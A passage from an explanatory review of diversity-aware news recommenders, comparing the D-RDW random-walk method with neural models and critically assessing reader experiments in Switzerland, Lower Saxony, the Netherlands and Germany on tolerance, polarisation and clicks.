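D-RDW met its targets for tone and party exactly, but so did all three neural models when re-ranked with greedy KL. A publisher that already has a neural recommender could therefore get the same balance by adding a re-ranker. The re-rankers may have done this well partly because the models in this test ranked the whole pool, which gave them more than a short list to choose from. D-RDW balances only the attributes that editors choose to set targets for. Li and colleagues deliberately set no target for topics, and D-RDW's Gini score for topics was 0.798, about the same as the best neural model's 0.791.

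D-RDW had a clearer advantage in fragmentation. It scored 0.394, compared with roughly 0.58 to 0.63 for the neural models with and without re-ranking, so its readers had more stories in common. The target can't fully explain the lower score, because the older walks with erasure scored 0.443 without a target.

D-RDW also used far less energy than the neural models. Preparing it took 2.81 watt-seconds, compared with 327 to 523 for training them. A publisher could therefore update its recommendations more often, which is useful when articles go out of date within hours. RP3-beta took just as little energy to prepare, though, and much less to produce the lists, at 1.27 watt-seconds compared with D-RDW's 11.76.

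D-RDW did worse on alternative voices, scoring 0.107 against about 0.06 for the plain neural models. Li and colleagues count a low score as better because it means that minority and majority voices appear in about the same proportions as in the newspaper. Re-ranking raised the neural models' scores too, so the party and tone targets may have changed who appeared in the lists. The score doesn't show whether minorities gained or lost space, and it depends on a rough definition of a minority voice. In their own test, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues counted any named person without a Wikipedia page as a minority voice, which would include an unknown company manager but exclude a famous refugee.

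In the Danish data, about 12 per cent of articles were clearly positive or negative, but the tone target was 40 per cent. D-RDW's lists were therefore more emotional than the tabloid they came from. Li and colleagues treated the resulting high activation score as a success because they wanted a variety of emotions, but Vrijenhoek and colleagues expect low activation from a deliberative recommender, because a calm, rational tone suits the deliberative model. The party target is only a proxy for viewpoints, because an article that ridicules the opposition still counts as one that mentions it.

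None of the methods predicted clicks well. D-RDW had an AUC of 0.554, which means that, given an article the reader clicked and one she didn't, D-RDW ranked the clicked one higher about 55 times in 100. The neural models did about as well, scoring from 0.549 to 0.564, and Li and colleagues note that even state-of-the-art algorithms reach only around 0.6 on news data. D-RDW's AUC describes the walk's predictions before the software applies the target, so it doesn't show how many clicks a publisher would lose by replacing a personalised list with a balanced one.

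### Other datasets and real readers

The group released its code as Informfully Recommenders, an open-source toolkit that labels articles by tone and party, runs the algorithms, calculates the measures and can send the recommendation lists to an app for experiments. Heitz and colleagues used it to repeat the test on an English dataset from Microsoft News and a German one on migration. D-RDW met its tone and party targets on both datasets, but its other advantages were less consistent. On the English data, its AUC fell to 0.511, barely above chance, while the neural models reached 0.593 to 0.626. On the German data, its fragmentation score was 0.737, no better than the best neural model's 0.730.

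The German readers had opened fewer than six articles each on average, compared with about 112 in the Danish data. With so few links, three-step walks couldn't find 20 articles, so the team had to use five. Random walks may therefore suit sites with regular readers better than those where most people arrive from a search engine and leave after one article.

The datasets also cover uneventful periods. In *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, Vrijenhoek (2026) found that none of four widely used public collections, including the Danish and English ones, covers the weeks around a national election. Researchers therefore can't use them to test how a party target would work when parties dominate the news.

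All these tests were offline, meaning that the software used old records and nobody read the new lists. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building*, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe the limits of this approach from their experience of sending subscribers a personalised newsletter. They say that many readers look only at the headlines, so clicks can miss both satisfaction and annoyance. They consider measures of content and clicks necessary but not sufficient, and also survey their subscribers. The Danish click records show only what people did with the lists they got at the time, not whether a hockey fan who suddenly gets twelve articles about political parties would read them, skip them or stop using the site.

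## Do diverse recommendations change readers?

Bernstein's group tested diverse recommendations on readers before it developed D-RDW. In its first experiment, people in German-speaking Switzerland used a news app for five weeks and then answered a survey. Heitz, Lischka and colleagues conclude from the results, in *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (2022), that diverse recommendations can help to depolarise democratic societies, but their figures support a narrower claim.

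### The Swiss news app

The app combined articles, including paid content, contributed by the tabloid *Blick*, the dailies *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ) and *Tages-Anzeiger*, the public broadcaster SRF, the right-wing weekly *Weltwoche* and the left-wing weekly *WOZ*. No other app on the Swiss market offered such a mix at the time. The app hid each article's source so that readers couldn't choose by outlet. Heitz and colleagues don't report that any of the six outlets adopted the recommender.

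A market research company recruited 265 people who followed the news more than once a week and paid them 42 francs each. The researchers assigned 20 per cent to a diverse feed, 20 per cent to a narrow one and 60 per cent to a control group that saw the newest articles first. They analysed only the 151 people who used the app for at least three hours or rated many articles. That left 28 in the diverse group, 35 in the narrow group and 88 in the control group.

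The control group was so large because its members' reading habits determined the articles' political scores. Every participant first answered more than 20 questions on issues such as the minimum wage and the retirement age. The answers gave each person a score from −1 to +1 on two scales, left–right and conservative–liberal. The software then gave each article the average score of the people who read it for more than ten seconds. Readers who liked the article's politics counted three times, those who disliked them didn't count, and saving the article doubled a reader's weight.

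Suppose two readers at −0.6 on the left–right scale like an article about rents, two at −0.2 read it without rating it, and one at +0.8 dislikes its politics. Each like has a weight of 3, each unrated read has a weight of 1, and the dislike has a weight of 0. The weighted average is (6 × −0.6 + 2 × −0.2) / 8 = −0.5, so the article counts as left-wing. An article needed at least five readers from the control group before the software could recommend it to anyone else.

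This method measures who enjoys an article rather than what it argues. A neutral report on a strike could count as left-wing just because left-wing readers care more about strikes. The researchers checked 100 articles by hand and found that their topics and opinions were largely typical of the camp the software had put each article in.

People in the narrow group received articles whose scores matched their own. Heitz and colleagues call this feed "accuracy-optimized", but the software matched articles to readers' politics instead of predicting clicks, so the experiment can't show how a diverse feed compares with a newspaper's usual recommender. The diverse feed followed Helberger's participatory model. It covered the whole political spectrum, with more articles from the centre so that readers would have some in common, but it also leaned towards the reader's own side. On the left–right scale,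 the target for someone at −0.8 had 13 places for articles left of centre, 4 for the centre and 5 for the right.

The feeds changed what people read. The average distance between a reader's score and the scores of the articles she read was 0.21 in the narrow group, 0.35 in the control group and 0.43 in the diverse group. Over the five weeks, participants spent an average of 6.7 hours in the app and opened an average of 265 articles, and app use didn't differ significantly between the groups. They rated the news as moderately useful, at 3.71 out of 5, again without a clear difference between groups. But the diverse group had only 28 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest loss of interest.

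The diverse group also didn't rate its political knowledge or interest higher, or take part in politics more often, for example by voting or signing petitions. The diverse and narrow groups both had more faith than the control group in journalism's ability to help solve society's problems. Diversity can't fully explain this, since the narrow feed had a similar effect.

### Who became more tolerant?

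The main finding concerns tolerance. The survey asked participants how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that they could relate to political opinions different from their own. Heitz and colleagues report clearly higher tolerance in the diverse group than in the control group, especially among conservatives. However, their statistical model lets the effect vary with political position, which runs from 0 (conservative) to 1 (liberal). The predicted difference between the diverse group and the control group is therefore:

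difference = 1.443 − 2.567 × political position

| Political position | Diverse group compared with control | Narrow group compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (most conservative) | +1.44 | +0.58 |
| 0.5 (middle) | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| 1 (most liberal) | −1.12 | −0.24 |

These values are calculated from the coefficients in the published table, and Heitz and colleagues do not report them. The calculation assumes that the table's note gives the coding correctly. This is plausible, because if the scale ran from −1 to +1 instead, the predicted gain for the most conservative readers would be 4.01 points, which is more than the whole distance between 1 and 5.

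The coefficient of 1.443 thus applies only to a reader at the most conservative end of the scale. In the middle, the diverse feed had almost no advantage over the control feed and none over the narrow one. At the liberal end, the model predicts less tolerance with the diverse feed. Few if any participants were at the ends of the scale, and the published table gives no margin of error for these combined values, so the drop among liberals could be due to chance. Even so, the model doesn't support the claim that diverse news made readers in general more tolerant.

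The researchers also measured tolerance with a single question, which they asked only after the five weeks, so they couldn't see whether anyone had changed. Random assignment would normally make up for the missing first measurement, but they dropped light users after the experiment had begun. If each group started with 20 per cent of the 265 recruits, or 53 people, then 53 per cent of the diverse group and 66 per cent of the narrow group remained in the analysis. That gap may be due to chance, but if intolerant conservatives found the diverse feed annoying and stopped using the app, the conservatives who stayed would look more tolerant even though nobody had changed their mind.

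Participants didn't notice the difference between the feeds either. All three groups gave similar answers when asked whether the app covered several political opinions. News can influence people without their noticing, and Heitz and colleagues suggest that hiding the experimental conditions may have prevented a backlash. They still advise caution in interpreting the effects and recommend larger samples and experiments of six months or more. The Dagstuhl manifesto also calls for long-term studies.

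### An election in Lower Saxony

The next experiment took place before the state election in Lower Saxony, Germany, on 9 October 2022. Researchers in Hamburg and Mainz worked with the Zurich group and adapted its app. For four weeks participants received articles from four regional newspapers and two national dailies, and the software identified which parties each article mentioned.

Universität Hamburg's *When AI Selects Political News* describes a plan for three groups. One would see parties in proportion to their support in the polls, another would see every party equally often, and the third would see more of the three largest parties. Extra coverage can win a party votes, so the researchers planned to make the third group 1.4 times as large as each of the others to keep the experiment as a whole from favouring the small parties.

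*When Recommender Systems Select Political News*, a poster by Lischka, Heitz and colleagues, compares two groups of readers. A control group of 65 people saw the news as published, while a recommender gave 78 others more articles about small parties. The second group read more about the Greens, the liberal FDP and other small parties. Political knowledge differed between the groups for the FDP and the far right, and the researchers conclude that people read and know more when they see small-party news. They had deliberately recruited many supporters of small parties, who may have been more willing than average to read about them.

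Party preferences didn't differ between the groups, but the share voting for the Social Democrats did. The researchers don't attribute this difference to the app. In their analysis, participants' liking for the party before and after the experiment predicted whether they voted for it, but their feed did not. Controlling for preferences after the experiment could hide an effect of the feed that worked by changing those preferences, but this is unlikely here because the two groups liked the parties about equally. With 143 people, the study could only have detected a fairly large effect on votes. It would have missed a shift of one or two percentage points, which can decide a close election.

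*Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (Heitz, Lischka et al., 2023), the conference paper on the same experiment, reports that intensive reading about a party can change the direction of readers' attitudes towards its issues. Both findings can be true, even though they seem to differ, because a voter can change her mind about the Greens' energy policy without liking the party more or voting for it.

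The link between intensive reading and attitudes is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between the two groups. The researchers assigned the feeds at random, but participants chose how much to read about a party. Someone who was already starting to like the Greens' energy policy might read more about them for that reason.

### From news app to research platform

The Zurich group developed the app into Informfully, an open-source platform for experiments of this kind. It shows people recommendation lists on a phone or in a browser and records what they open. It can also deliver images, audio and video. According to Informfully's documentation, researchers can install the platform themselves or use the University of Zurich's hosted version. The service is free for research institutions.

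Heitz and colleagues have since added the algorithms from the Swiss and Lower Saxony studies to the Informfully Recommenders toolkit and adapted them to work on old records as well. Other teams can therefore test the algorithms offline and then repeat the experiments with more readers. Of the eleven other open-source frameworks that Heitz and colleagues compared in 2025, only one supported experiments with live users.

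### Larger experiments by other teams

Other researchers have tested diverse news on far more people, though for a much shorter time. In *It ain't easy*, Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 715 people in the Netherlands, who read articles about a proposed transgender law in a news app and then voted on it. The researchers varied how emotionally activating the language was and how many alternative voices appeared, two features that the RADio measures also cover.

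They then measured support for the policy, tolerance of the outcome, tolerance of other groups and willingness to take part in politics. After accounting for people's backgrounds and existing attitudes, Mattis and colleagues found very small effects at best. They also found that extreme diversification may make readers less satisfied. The Swiss study found no drop in satisfaction, but its diverse feed still leaned towards each reader's own side. The Dutch participants saw the articles only once, so effects could still build up over weeks or months.

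A single session can have some effect, however. *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (Ludwig, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments with 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. The researchers collected thousands of articles on migration and asked people of different political views to rate them. One recommender suggested articles liked by people whose politics were similar to the reader's. A balanced recommender took half its suggestions from articles liked by people with other politics. A control group chose from random articles.

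In both countries, the like-minded recommender slightly raised ideological polarisation, meaning participants' views on migration became more extreme than in the control group. Ludwig and colleagues found this effect only among political moderates. But the difference between moderates and people with extreme positions wasn't statistically significant, so the evidence that only moderates react is weak. The balanced recommender didn't change ideological polarisation.

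In Germany, the balanced recommender did affect affective polarisation, which is the gap between people's warmth towards their favourite party and towards the others. The researchers measured it on a scale from 0 to 100. The predicted difference from the control group is:

difference = −7.03 + 1.56 × political extremity

Extremity runs from 1 for the political centre to 6 for the far left or far right. The formula gives a fall of about 5.5 points for readers in the centre and a rise of about 2.3 points for those at the extremes, with the fall becoming a rise at an extremity of about 4.5. The American data showed no significant effect. As in the Swiss study, an average would hide opposite effects on different readers, but here the difference is between moderate and extreme readers rather than conservatives and liberals.

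It is also uncertain whether balance caused the improvement among German moderates. Left-wing Germans using the balanced recommender chose an average of 2.82 articles, out of a possible five, that people with similar politics had endorsed. With the like-minded recommender they chose 2.84, so the extra variety hardly changed what they read. Those in the control group, who were offered random articles, chose only 1.22. The balanced recommender therefore gave people more of what their own side liked than random selection did, and its effect may come partly from offering articles that other readers had rated highly.

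### More clicks

Publishers may worry that diverse lists will get fewer clicks. A test on the Dutch news site NU.nl, described in *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026), suggests that the effect on clicks depends on the method. The researchers divided the site's users into four groups for two weeks in January 2025. Two of the researchers work for the site's owner, DPG Media, whose editors were concerned that personalisation could narrow the topics people saw.

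The most successful method started with twice as many articles as the list needed, such as ten for a list of five, all close matches for the reader's interests. It then repeatedly removed the article whose text most resembled the others. Its click rate was 11.91 per cent, compared with 11.61 per cent without diversification. A simpler method rotated through the site's six broad topics and lowered the rate to 10.74 per cent, probably because it filled places with topics that readers didn't care about.

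In a later survey, readers rated the more diverse list 3.69 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.38 for the ordinary one. They rated its variety slightly lower, at 3.48 compared with 3.67, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. Only about 1.5 per cent of those invited answered, and the site showed the two versions in different weeks, so the survey is weaker evidence than the click rates.

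NU.nl's method compares texts and doesn't take political viewpoints into account. One of its main effects was to recommend less football. An earlier study by Mulder, Inel and colleagues came closer to testing political diversity. They found that more than 2,000 users of Blendle, a Dutch news aggregator, were willing to read recommendations with diverse viewpoints, and that the way the site presented the articles strongly influenced whether people read them.

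More clicks make it easier for a publisher to recommend diverse articles, but they aren't evidence that diversity affects democracy. Verachtert and colleagues didn't measure knowledge, tolerance or voting. A football fan who opens a story about interest rates instead of a third match report raises the click rate without reading an opposing view. Even when readers open more political articles, as they did in Lower Saxony, they may not vote differently.
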